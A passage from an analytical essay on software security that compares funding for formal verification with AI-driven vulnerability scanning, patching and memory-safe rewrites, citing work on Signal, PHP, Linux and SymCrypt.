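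Anthropic and Theorem's work on the 123 libraries used Rocq, which is older than any of this funding, so it didn't depend on Lean or its donors. The work on Signal's new component grew out of a collaboration between Signal and the company Cryspen that began in 2023, before most of the programmes existed.

DeepMind's proof is the result for which donors can most plausibly claim some credit, because the team wrote it in Lean. Lean FRO also has closer links to the work. It is part of Signal Shot, a joint project with Signal and the nonprofit Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the same protocol. Two of DeepMind's researchers on the Signal work, Chaudhuri and Pushmeet Kohli, sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science that Lean FRO's chief architect also helps run.

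*signal shot pre launch*, a presentation on Leonardo de Moura's website, says that verifying something as large as Signal would be "slow and painful" without a new Lean framework for handling thousands of small claims. The framework was designed for tools such as Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean, but DeepMind verified the compiled program instead. DeepMind may therefore have needed little beyond Lean and the Signal Foundation's earlier work. A saving of some weeks seems plausible on a job that took four weeks in all, but nobody outside Google could say much more.

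There is no sign that funding for formal verification made any of the attack milestones arrive earlier. ARIA's toolkit is unfinished, DARPA's mathematics teams only started in 2026, and the models that found the flaws came from laboratories with far larger budgets. OpenAI's audit of PHP did affect timing, since Calif found the flaws some weeks before Wiz, but that money was for finding bugs rather than for verification.

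The gap for proofs about software was about four months, and earmarked funding seems to have shortened it by about one. This record excludes ARIA's cybersecurity teams because they have had time for only one or two sprints.

### What is still unprotected

Protection is still worth adding after the first attacks by AI, because attackers keep improving and can make a harmless bug dangerous. PHP's developers had known about some of the underlying problems since 2024, when people judged them too complicated to exploit. Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at Wiz, said that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". Other projects presumably also know of bugs that they once had good reason to ignore.

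The best remaining argument for proof is that a program proved free of memory errors has none for a better model to find, whereas the search for flaws to patch has to start again whenever a better model comes out.

Some of the targets are much harder than a cipher. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's models found a flaw in Caliptra, a component meant to stop a chip from running unapproved firmware. The models also found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can run safely inside the kernel. Other software relies on these components for its security, so a proof about an application guarantees less if the components beneath it can fail.

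If verified code spreads to thousands of products, someone will have to keep all their proofs valid, sometimes even when the code hasn't changed. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code he verified seven years earlier. The code is still correct, but the newest version of the prover no longer accepts the proof. He never found the several days he needed to repair it, so he gave the job to an AI agent.

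### Finding bugs, patching and rewriting

Defenders can already buy other kinds of protection. In under two months, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, about eight times the number of libraries in its verification project. The scans found 6,202 suspected serious flaws. Anthropic and outside firms had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 62.4% as serious, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities*. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the reports are serious flaws that need fixing.

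Fixing security flaws is slower than finding them. Calif had found the PHP flaws and built exploits by early August, and the fix came out about 11 weeks later. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation blamed the delay on how its security team makes decisions and a lack of resources. The proposed fixes also had drawbacks.

More money could at least have helped with resources. ARIA's average cybersecurity award of £2.75m would pay ten maintainers £137,500 a year for two years. For a project like PHP, I think paying maintainers would have been a better use of the money in 2024 than starting to verify the language, since the verification was very unlikely to be finished in time.

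Governments are mostly paying for the faster methods. Britain's October package includes £130m for cyber defence, with plans for AI tools that look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The £130m is about six times what ARIA is spending on its verified security projects. CNA reports that the same package has £165m for biological threats, against which proofs about software do little.

Patching has limits even when it is well funded. An earlier audit by the security company Quarkslab rated PHP's general security as good, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. Two days after the October fix, Cloudflare reported that a related flaw affected even fully patched versions. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy expects more old bugs to surface but thinks there is "only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If he is right, AI could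 eventually remove most of these bugs from important software, and proof would have less of an advantage. This hasn't happened yet, as the number of vulnerabilities reported in 2026 is on course to be about double the previous record.

Rewriting software in a memory-safe language such as Rust is a more lasting repair, because the language prevents a program from reading or writing memory that it shouldn't. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* says both PHP flaws were memory errors, so a safe Rust version of the affected code should not have had them. Nobody would have needed to write a specification, because "no memory errors" is the same requirement for every program.

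Rewriting code in Rust doesn't remove logic errors, such as a mistake about who may own a file. Anthropic's tests found a flaw of this kind in macOS that could let a local user take ownership of files and gain full control of the computer. Rust's guarantees also depend on its compiler, just as Lean's depend on its kernel, and a bug in either can undermine them. Claude found a case in which the compiler accepted safe Rust code that used memory the program had already released.

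The methods can be combined, as Microsoft is doing with SymCrypt. Rust rules out most memory errors with little effort, so the proofs are mainly needed to show that the code computes what the cryptographic standard requires. A funder could similarly divide its money among patches for software that people can't replace soon, memory-safe languages for code that developers are rewriting anyway, and proofs for the small components that everything else depends on.
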